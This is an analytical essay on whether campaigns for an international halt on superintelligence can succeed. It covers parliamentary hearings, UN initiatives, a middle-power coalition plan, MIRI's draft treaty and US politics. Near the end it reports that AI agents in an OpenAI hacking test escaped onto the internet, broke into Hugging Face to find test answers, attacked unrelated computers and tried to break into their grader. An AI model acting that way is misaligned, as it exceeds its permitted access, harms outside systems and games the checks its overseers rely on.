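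Canadian parliamentary committees have also heard from halt advocates. ControlAI has testified to House committees on ethics and industry and to Senate committees on human rights and on transport and communications. Miotti, posting as Andrea, says ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Witnesses included Miotti, Buteau, Connor Leahy, Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. According to the House of Commons record, Leahy told MPs that Canada should prevent the development of superintelligence within its borders, and he called for an international agreement to restrict precursors such as recursive self-improvement. Most of these witnesses already wanted a halt or something close to it, so the hearings are better evidence that advocates can reach parliamentarians than that parliamentarians agree with them.

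The Canadian government has moved towards oversight of AI but has not come close to prohibiting it. In September 2026 the prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a global "technology stability" body. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, avoided a direct answer when asked whether AI posed an existential risk, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). On the same day Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would put up to $300 million into LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to develop a safer kind of AI. Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* that when a journalist asked Solomon a week later whether Canada was leading the international effort, he pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules for chatbots.

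### Germany, Brussels and Delhi

ControlAI's German campaign is at a much earlier stage. In early 2026 ControlAI increased the number of lawmakers it had briefed in Canada and Germany combined from about 50 to more than 100, but its German statement lists only one supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. The statement still includes the phrase "Canada should negotiate", apparently left over from the Canadian version.

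In February 2026 PauseAI held a conference at the European Parliament and organised an email campaign around that month's AI summit in India. The international AI summits had become a less promising place to seek a treaty as their hosts moved the focus away from safety. Britain called its 2023 event the "AI Safety Summit", France called its 2025 event the "AI Action Summit" and India called its event the "AI Impact Summit".

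### The United Nations

In the UN General Assembly debate of September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The secretary-general, António Guterres, named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

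On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 political leaders backed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and South Africa. They asked for mandatory testing before deployment, independent evaluations and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when an AI system crossed a capability threshold.

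This institution would resemble the agency PauseAI proposed in 2024, but without the power to refuse a training run. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* pointed out that the leaders did not explicitly propose a slowdown. Their statement is not binding, and they left the thresholds for later negotiation.

Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, called by France, which held the Council's presidency. Bengio told members that no country could contain the risks alone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and building ways for states to verify what frontier systems can do, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier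 AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

Other states can therefore put loss of control on the agenda over Washington's objections, but they have not done the same for a halt. Halt advocates have had little part in the UN's work, apart from Aaron Scher's invitation to speak to Guterres's scientific advisers. The French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley launched the main civil-society effort, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in September 2025 with 20 partner organisations. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, a deadline that governments look certain to miss.

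The UN also has limited power to impose a halt. The United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution. The General Assembly can vote to start treaty negotiations, but it cannot force a country that stays out to comply with the resulting treaty.

### What middle powers could withhold

Amadori's plan for ControlAI tries to get around this by giving middle powers a way to force a decision. It builds on *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which argues that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI will also improve it fastest, so its lead can only grow. Countries that cannot compete would have to attach themselves to a superpower and hope that it kept control of its AI and respected their sovereignty. Amadori argues that they should instead form a coalition against superintelligence while they still have bargaining power.

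Members would accept inspections like those in MIRI's draft agreement. They would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the system, and imports of AI services from them. If a country outside the system moved on to more dangerous research, all members would jointly impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. As the coalition grew, countries outside it would lose more by staying out, until one superpower could badly hurt the other by joining.

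The agreement would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have over 20% of world GDP but only about 9% of the population, so the coalition would need India or many other large developing countries to meet the population condition. A coalition that barely met the GDP condition would have a smaller economy than the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output. Its members might well suffer more from an embargo than the Americans would.

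Chips are the coalition's best source of leverage because so few companies can make the most advanced ones. MIRI has described who controls the main steps:

| Step | Leading companies | Home country | Signed the September statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia | United States | No |
| Making the most advanced lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | Yes |
| Manufacturing the chips | TSMC | Taiwan | No |
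| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | No |

The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) lists the Netherlands among the signatories. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* reports that South Korea did not sign. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施* reports that Japan, which supplies many of the industry's chemicals and machines, did not sign either. South Korea, Japan and Taiwan all rely on American military protection. If they would not sign a non-binding statement about testing, they are unlikely to join an embargo.

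The Dutch government alone could do considerable damage by stopping ASML from selling and servicing its machines. Nobody could then readily expand production of the best chips, and existing production would eventually suffer. But TSMC would keep the machines it has and American companies would keep their chips, so the laboratories could continue for years. American retaliation could take effect much sooner, because ASML makes key parts of its light sources in San Diego. The same threat would have less effect on China, because the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines there.

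An import ban on AI services would cost American companies revenue, but it would also deprive the coalition's own businesses of tools that their foreign competitors kept. Uppsala University (2026) warned that countries that limit their use of AI to avoid dependence risk falling irreversibly behind economically and militarily. The threat of military action, such as an attack on an American data centre, is the least credible, because most of the likely members have no nuclear weapons and many expect the United States to defend them.

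A critic of Amadori's plan objected that Washington could pressure members individually and make early defection attractive. The reply conceded that the first version of the plan had not addressed this, and suggested heavy penalties for defectors. Penalties might keep members in, but they would also give nervous governments another reason not to join. The reply also conceded that the plan ultimately depends on governments deeply believing in the danger, a belief ControlAI tries to instill through its briefings.

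Few governments seem close to that. At a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, a policy adviser said "nothing would happen" if Carney called for a pause in AI development, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. The adviser thought Canada needed a coalition before such a statement would have any effect. Another speaker said some staff at the leading laboratories wanted middle powers to step in because they did not trust the American government to act in good faith.

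Middle powers are also getting advice to pursue other strategies. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "sovereign AI" strategies, in which countries influence, develop and use AI to suit their own interests. The Uppsala memo proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models, which would add a competitor to the race ControlAI wants to stop. Forethought doubts that these countries could catch up, and suggests that they bargain for access to frontier AI and for a guarantee that superintelligence will refuse to crush them. Finance ministers would probably prefer any of these options to a trade war with the United States.

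ControlAI could also give this leverage more weight when choosing countries. Its planned expansion across the G7 would include Japan but leave out the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Germany is a better choice than its lack of leading AI laboratories suggests, because the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's most advanced machines. But if chips are the coalition's main source of leverage, a few dozen committed members of the Dutch parliament would be more useful to ControlAI than the same number of Canadian members.

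### MIRI's draft agreement

Keeping a halt in force would be harder than getting states to start one, and MIRI has worked out in detail what it would require. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and his colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let everyone else continue, another country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that eventually covers nearly the whole world.

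The United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides unanimously, so either could block a decision. A technical body under the council would carry out inspections and update the rules. Three limits would apply to training:

- above 10²² FLOP, developers would need approval and would have to accept monitoring;
- above 10²³ FLOP, nobody could give an existing model further training;
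- above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody could train a model at all.

The highest limit is a tenth of the threshold at which ControlAI would start requiring licences. By 2025, companies had passed it with models somewhat behind the frontier, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using that model, but nobody could train another on the same scale. To train a model between the lower and upper limits, a developer would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). An American university training a model that size would therefore need a Chinese official's permission.

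To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move the hardware to a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone who hid a cluster of that size could do a little unapproved training but could not quickly train a forbidden model. Intelligence agencies would look for larger hidden clusters using sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and members could demand inspections at short notice. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories.

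Limits on computation would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁴ in just over two years. MIRI would therefore also prohibit research that makes general AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It would check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and protected whistleblowers, which it thinks feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because a few researchers developing an idea are harder to detect than a large data centre, which uses enough electricity to attract attention.

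If a government tried to build superintelligence anyway, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch narrow cyber or military attacks on its facilities. A member could leave after a year's notice, but would first have to help ensure that it kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence. It is hard to see who could make the United States or China meet that condition.

Under the draft agreement, the United States would lose its technological lead and admit foreign inspectors to its most valuable data centres. China would have to accept the same supervision of its chip industry, which it has been building to escape dependence on the United States. Scher and his colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree. They want the text to be ready if that changes, and propose smaller steps that could come first. The two countries would begin with a joint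 promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials and give notice of major training runs. The incident channel that the two countries announced in September 2026 fits this sequence, though it does not limit training.

MIRI argues that the agreement could survive without every country joining. But its argument concerns holdouts that have few chips and depend on trade with members, and it still treats the United States and China as necessary members. A coalition of Canada, Germany and the Netherlands would instead leave out most of the chips and nearly all the leading laboratories. Miotti seems to accept that persuading middle powers cannot replace persuading Washington. In the online magazine Persuasion, he asks the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and work for an international agreement.

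### Signals from China

American opponents of a halt often argue that China would never agree to one. MIRI has tried to answer them with *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo that collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 against "reckless competition among countries", and in July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control". In September 2026 the committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI standards described a trend towards AI that improves itself, questioned whether people could keep control of it, and listed deception and disobedience among the risks.

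Some prominent scientists go further. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council in 2023 that AI might cause human extinction, and he has signed a call to pause large AI experiments. Andrew Yao, who helps lead China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, has asked for attention to existential risks.

The memo is good evidence that some senior Chinese officials take loss of control seriously, which makes it harder to dismiss negotiations as pointless, but it is weak evidence that China would accept a halt. None of the government statements in it proposes a limit on training. The officials ask for rules, early warnings and human control, and a government can support all of these while building more capable AI as fast as it can. The scientists who speak most plainly about extinction do not set policy. MIRI also selected the quotations to show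 willingness to cooperate, so they don't indicate how common the opposite view is.

China's actions have been less encouraging than the speeches. MIRI cites the founding of the Chinese safety institute as a promising sign, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the institute's main function was to represent China in international discussions. China did not sign the September statement, and Mesazhi reported that Beijing, like Washington, had rejected calls to slow AI development. MIRI acknowledges elsewhere that China is also trying to replicate each part of the advanced chip supply chain. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, has warned that strategic competition could overshadow the new US-China dialogue on AI.

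Chinese officials and MIRI also favor different forums. Chinese officials repeatedly say that they want to govern AI within the UN framework, where China can seek support from many developing countries. MIRI's council would initially have two members, the United States and China. China might prefer the council because it would make China formally equal to the United States, but the statements MIRI has collected do not show that it does.

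If China offered to let foreigners verify its largest training runs, provided the United States did the same, that would be much stronger evidence of its intentions than another speech. Beijing has little reason to make that offer while the White House rejects global governance of AI, so the lack of one does not prove that China would refuse a serious American proposal.

### Treaties that began without the major powers

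Critics could object that if neither superpower joins, a treaty would not bind the countries closest to building superintelligence. Germany and Canada would be promising not to build something they were not close to building. The two countries could answer that their laws would stop laboratories from moving there to escape a later American ban, that a finished treaty would save time after a disaster, and that other treaties have influenced countries that never joined them.

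The best example is the ban on anti-personnel landmines. Negotiations that included the major military powers had failed to produce a ban when, in 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to sign their own treaty in Ottawa the following year. He worked with an international coalition of campaigners, and 122 states signed in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

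The Mine Ban Treaty had a considerable effect even without the countries that did not join. Its members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines, most countries that had produced them stopped, and legal trade in mines almost ceased. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, although mine clearance and the end of several wars also contributed. The United States largely stopped using anti-personnel mines even though it never joined.

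But the ban did not stop countries that badly wanted mines. Russia has laid huge numbers of them in Ukraine since 2022, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with American mines. Five members that border Russia have since left the treaty to have the option of using mines. One is Finland, whose president launched September's statement on AI.

AI is also a harder case than landmines. A country that gave up mines made its own fields safer regardless of what Russia did, but giving up superintelligence does not protect a country if an American company builds it. Mines were cheap weapons that most armies could do without, while many governments expect AI to determine which countries are rich and powerful.

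The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer parallel. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it at UN negotiations that every nuclear-armed state boycotted. It came into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up its weapons because of it. The United States took part from the start in negotiating the agreements that did limit nuclear arsenals, including the ones MIRI uses as models for its inspections.

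## Whether a halt can do without the US president

A treaty without the United States can still change what other countries do, but it cannot make Washington give up something it badly wants. This is the basis for the most serious charge against halt advocates, which has four premises:

1. A halt needs the United States.
2. The United States cannot impose or join a halt against the will of its president.
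3. Donald Trump refuses, and will go on refusing until his term ends on 20 January 2029.
4. Superintelligence may arrive before that date.

If all this is true, a campaign could persuade half the British Parliament and still not stop anyone from building superintelligence. Organisations that know this and carry on would be keeping busy to avoid admitting that they have lost.

The word "may" in the last premise makes the charge weaker than it sounds. If superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving by January 2029, halt advocates will almost certainly have another president to persuade first. If the chance is 90%, they have little worth doing except changing Trump's mind.

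### Acting without Washington

The first premise looks right for the next two years. Even a Dutch refusal to supply chip-making machines would take years to hurt the American laboratories, and Trump would probably have left office by then.

The second premise is too broad, because a state such as California could ban the training of superintelligence within its borders without the president's consent. But no state has come close to passing such a law. If one did, a company could move its training runs to Texas, and the state could not sign a treaty with China.

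### The votes in Congress

Before the midterms, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. By late November, Democrats had won at least 259 House seats, with three races undecided, and 56 Senate seats (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). The Senate figure includes two independents who caucus with them (Outlook India, *A Third Impeachment?*, 2026).

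| Action | House votes | Senate votes | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees | What the president must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass an ordinary law | 218 | 60 to end debate | 4 senators | Sign it, or let it take effect unsigned |
| Override a veto | 290 | 67 | 31 representatives and 11 senators | Nothing |
| Approve a treaty | None | 67 | 11 senators | Negotiate and ratify it |
| Approve an international agreement by ordinary law | 218 | 60 to end debate | 4 senators | Negotiate it and sign the law |

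An override would therefore need every Democrat, plus about 18% of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators. Press reports name only a handful of supporters for the Sanders-Casar bill, none of them Republican. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI in September, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), but she is a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the easier senators to persuade.

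In his first term Trump vetoed ten bills, and Congress overrode him once, on the annual defence bill, less than three weeks before he left office. Republicans joined the override because they wanted the rest of that bill. Halt advocates could try to attach a ban to a bill that is equally hard to vote down, although party leaders would probably remove it before the final vote.

Even if Congress overrode a veto, Trump would still be in charge of the officials who had to enforce the ban. Congress could partly work around this by letting state attorneys general sue companies that broke the law, but it could not make him negotiate a treaty. The Senate can approve a treaty only after a president has agreed it with another country, and the president can still decline to ratify it.

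After 2029, a president who wanted a halt would still need 67 senators to approve a treaty. It would be easier to submit an AI agreement to Congress for approval by ordinary legislation, as was done with the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. But a later president could abandon such an agreement, as presidents have also done with full treaties.

Congress can do several things without Trump's signature:

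- Committees can subpoena executives and the results of their companies' safety tests.
- Either chamber can refuse to pass a law that overrides state AI rules.
- The Senate can reject the president's nominees, including those who would run AI policy.
- Either chamber can refuse money for a programme it dislikes, though withholding a whole spending bill may shut down much of the government.
- Both chambers can pass a resolution asking for a treaty, which would have no legal force.
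- The House can impeach the president, and 67 senators can remove him.

WFTV's *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* reported that Democrats already plan to use their subpoena powers, mainly to investigate Trump, and that their House leader has not ruled out a third impeachment. Removing Trump would do little for a halt, since his successor would be JD Vance, who warned the Paris summit against excessive regulation. Subpoenas look more useful because they could reveal internal evidence of danger that companies would prefer to keep private. But hearings cannot stop a training run, so the second premise largely holds for the federal government.

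### What Trump refuses and what he accepts

Trump's public statements suggest he is unlikely to support a halt. On 14 September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, he wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX". He added that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

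Trump took the same position at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. António Guterres had asked for "the responsible pacing of AI" (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Less than an hour later, Trump told delegates that the people who now say AI will kill everyone had earlier said the same of global warming. "We will only encourage super intelligence," he said, and promised not to "rein it in" (Mint, *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*).

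Trump was using "super intelligence" as a new name for all AI, so he had promised to encourage the whole AI industry, including companies that make chatbots for banks as well as those trying to build superintelligence. A week later he ordered federal agencies to adopt the term and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The new name is still a problem for halt advocates, because someone who learned it from the president could easily mistake a ban on superintelligence for a ban on all AI.

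His administration's actions have been more mixed. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may let the government examine these models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners.

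Developers can decline the review. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore can't use the order to build a licensing system, but Congress or a later order could still create one. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking might not be reviewed. The review happens when a company is ready to share a model, whereas a halt would have to apply before or during training.

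Donald Trump's AI order only invites companies to cooperate, whereas Joe Biden's required them to report their largest training runs. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) therefore overstates the reversal when it calls the order "a full circle" after 17 months. Still, an administration that had dismissed AI safety was now asking to inspect the most capable models before release, which it had little reason to do if it thought they were harmless.

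The administration had also been willing to force companies to act. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This appears to be the action against Fable that a reader raised with PauseAI's Maxime Fournes. Biden's order gave no official that power. Trump's officials stopped people from using a model, though not from training one, and they overruled a leading American laboratory without waiting for Congress.

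Trump also seems to object less to dealing with China than to dealing with the UN. On a Tuesday he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and by that Friday his government had announced an incident channel and a dialogue on AI with Beijing. Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* had reported before the summit that the two governments were discussing the channel. Neither government has said it will discuss limits on training. Still, the arrangement suits MIRI's proposed two-country council better than plans for a UN agency.

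Four days after the announcement, on 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force. On 3 December officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic), and each company agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

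That wording addresses the kind of escape that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Auditors with real access to the laboratories could also help a government that later wanted to verify a halt. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord does not limit what companies may train.

Nothing since the midterms suggests that Trump is moving towards a slowdown. On 6 November he said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and called it "GOLD" for the states that accept it, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. A month later, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that he still did not share the fear of losing control of AI and thought nobody could slow its development. iDNES.cz also ran a headline saying that he and Xi had agreed on the need for safety measures.

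The third premise is right about a halt, but it is wrong if it means that Trump will accept no controls. He has accepted inspections and audits, as long as they let the companies continue training. These steps have not brought him closer to accepting a halt on training, and they may make one less likely by letting him tell worried voters that he has dealt with the problem.

### January 2029 and the forecasts

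From early December 2026 Trump has a little over 25 months left in office. Forecasts made this year disagree widely about what could happen in that time:

- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance in May that by the end of 2028 an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement.
- Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, put the first general AI system at October 2032 when they answered in July.
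- In the Forecasting Research Institute's June survey, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, assuming that it arrives this century at all. The institute has since said that this expert is probably underestimating progress.

These people were predicting different events, none of which was superintelligence itself. Clark's prediction is the closest to what halt advocates fear, because an AI that builds better AI could reach superintelligence soon afterwards. A halt would therefore have to begin some time before superintelligence arrived.

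Suppose that each of the other two dates marks an even chance of arrival, and that the chance is the same every month until then. The Metaculus date then gives roughly a 22% chance of arrival before Trump leaves office, and the expert's date roughly 6%. MIRI's 2023 poll of its own researchers also points to 2032.

On those odds, waiting for the next president is dangerous but far from hopeless. If Clark is right, the charge is much stronger, and an organisation that agrees with him should put a large share of its effort into the present administration. Halt advocates often warn that very little time remains, and the more firmly they believe this, the harder it is for them to justify a plan that waits until 2029 for a willing president.

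### Appeals to conservatives and the White House

The Future of Life Institute, an ally of the halt advocates, made the most visible attempt to win over Trump's supporters. Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed its Statement on Superintelligence, and The Independent's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* described their inclusion as an attempt to appeal to Trump's movement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and one of Trump's earliest supporters and advisers, also signed. White House officials were unmoved. Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, had recently dismissed existential risk, and David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

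The institute tried again on 15 September 2026 with the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day meeting in Washington. Bannon spoke directly after Bernie Sanders to nearly 300 people, and NPR found little agreement between the two men about what to do. Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence, and hoped that Trump and Xi would negotiate a pause when they met the following week. Bannon said "We're not doomers" and asked for curbs on exchanges of chips, technology and knowledge with China. He also wanted to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories.

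Bannon's support therefore has both benefits and drawbacks for advocates of a halt. He is more credible than Sanders when telling Republican voters that the heads of AI companies do not deserve their trust. But most plans for a halt require China to admit inspectors and accept limits on its companies, and China would be less likely to agree while the US was expelling Chinese scientists. A coalition united by opposition to AI executives may also split when it has to choose between a treaty with Xi and tighter technology restrictions on China.

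Republican leaders in Congress had not changed their position either. House Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported guardrails but that companies should be responsible for policing safety. He rejected a moratorium, saying China would overtake the United States. That is also the main argument in the White House for racing, so an offer from China to accept verification would probably do more to change Johnson's mind than another conservative's signature.

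MIRI, ControlAI and PauseAI US have kept asking the US government to act, but the meetings they describe in their published accounts are with legislators and their staff. ControlAI has briefed the British prime minister's office but has reported no comparable briefing for the White House.

They may have asked for meetings and received no answer, or held some and kept quiet about them. They may also, plausibly, have judged an hour with a wavering senator more useful than an hour with Sacks. They show little sign of ever having campaigned to influence the executive, so it would be wrong to say that they gave up on it. The lack of such a campaign is still a weakness. ControlAI's theory is that legislators, journalists and voters will eventually move the executive, but it was written for governments in general. This president dismisses experts, and it was the heads of the AI companies who got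 him to sign something on AI safety.

A serious attempt to persuade the administration would not cost much. It could start with Republicans whom Trump trusts and with the officials who handle cybersecurity, since they have already gotten one model withdrawn. If it failed, a public record of the refusals would show donors that somebody had asked the administration directly.

### What a shock could change

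Halt advocates first respond to the charge by questioning whether Trump will keep refusing. Leaders sometimes reverse themselves after a disaster, as George W. Bush did over a homeland security department. Sanders thinks Trump might do the same. "He is not stupid," he told NPR, and "he changes his mind every day" (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

Trump's record in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic supports Sanders's optimism but also gives reason for caution. On 26 February 2020 Trump said that the number of American cases would soon be close to zero. On 16 March he asked the country to work from home where possible and avoid gatherings of more than ten people. Eight days later he said he hoped to reopen the country by Easter, although he then extended the guidelines through April. A frightened president can accept enormous economic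 costs within weeks but want to end them almost immediately, while a halt would have to last for years.

A shock could also push the president away from a halt. If a Chinese model caused the damage, he might decide that American companies had to move faster. The incidents of summer 2026 were shocks of a sort, and he responded with an accord that lets development continue. A larger shock might produce a stronger response, but advocates cannot count on one that changes his mind and still leaves time for a treaty.

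### What preparation and the next election could change

The second reply is that a prepared coalition would shorten the delay once a willing president took office. On this view, Trump may never agree, but the conclusion drawn from the fourth premise doesn't follow, because work done now could lead to an earlier halt even if none is possible before 2029.

The Ottawa landmine treaty took about 14 months from Canada's invitation to the signing, with a willing host and no need for Russia or China to take part. At that speed, a president who began on the first day in office could sign an AI treaty in the spring of 2030. Negotiations that began without a draft, a method of inspection or any senators who understood the subject could easily take two years longer.

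By the same rough calculation from the Metaculus date, a halt that began in January 2030 would come too late in about 31% of cases, and one that began in January 2032 in about 46%. If preparation saved those two years, it would cut the risk of being too late by about 15 percentage points. This is a good argument for MIRI's draft agreement and for briefing members of Congress who will still be in office in 2029, but a weaker one for campaigning in countries that have neither laboratories nor a place in the chip supply chain.

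The last reply is that voters will choose the next president. The third premise therefore applies only to Trump, who cannot run again, and advocates can start trying to persuade his possible successors long before January 2029. Candidates will start declaring in 2027, and the first primaries come early in 2028. Prospective candidates are easiest to meet at that stage, and many have not yet taken a firm position on superintelligence.

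MIRI is allowed to brief candidates but not to support one, while ControlAI's American arm can do some election work. PauseAI US has local volunteers who could question candidates at public meetings. Voters still rank AI well below the cost of living, so a candidate could make a vague promise and forget it. A commitment to start negotiations with China on a verified limit on training would be harder to evade.

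Advocates need such commitments from Republicans too. If only Democrats made them, the plan would depend on a Democrat winning the presidency, and that president would still need Republican votes in the Senate unless Democrats made further large gains in 2028.

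## What the campaigns caused and what events caused

In early 2025 hardly anyone outside a few non-profits talked about banning superintelligence. By December 2026 legislators in London and Washington had introduced bills to ban it, and the heads of four leading laboratories had agreed that AI should develop more slowly. Halt advocates had worked hard in between, but AI agents had also broken into other companies' computers, and those break-ins might have started much the same debate without the campaigns.

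The campaigns caused a result if, without them, it would not have happened or would have come later or in a weaker form. To judge their effect, we can imagine a world in which halt advocates shut down in January 2025, but companies trained the same models and the same agents escaped in July 2026. To judge the effect of the escapes, we can imagine a world with the campaigns but no escapes. The two effects need not add up to 100%. If a bill needed both a text prepared by the campaigns and a sponsor frightened by the escapes, it would be missing from both worlds and could be attributed entirely to either cause.

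### The incidents and the warnings from inside

In mid-July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when more than a thousand of them got onto the internet, set up an unauthorised message board, and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI took one to two weeks to notice, depending on the account. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published its investigation on 26 August. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, reports that METR found agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed copies of themselves to help the group succeed, and tried to break into the program that was grading them. By early September Anthropic and Meta had admitted to intrusions by their own models.

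People inside the industry also spoke out. In July employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote a post accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* credits the post with setting off a frenzy of articles.

A few days later his former chief executive called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives his two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what agents could do when they pursued aims their makers did not intend. He warned that within six to twelve months more capable agents might take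 over enough computers to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan had three steps:

- Independent evaluators would work permanently inside each laboratory, with the access of an employee.
- Laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with an exemption from antitrust law.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with China in four stages, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause.

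Amodei hoped to gain a year or two but did not ask for a halt. He wanted tighter chip controls so that China could not use the time to catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within 48 hours.

Meanwhile, the models were visibly improving. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Nobody had verified the proof when Alexander Wang, who runs AI at Meta, warned that superintelligence was arriving.

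### The order of events

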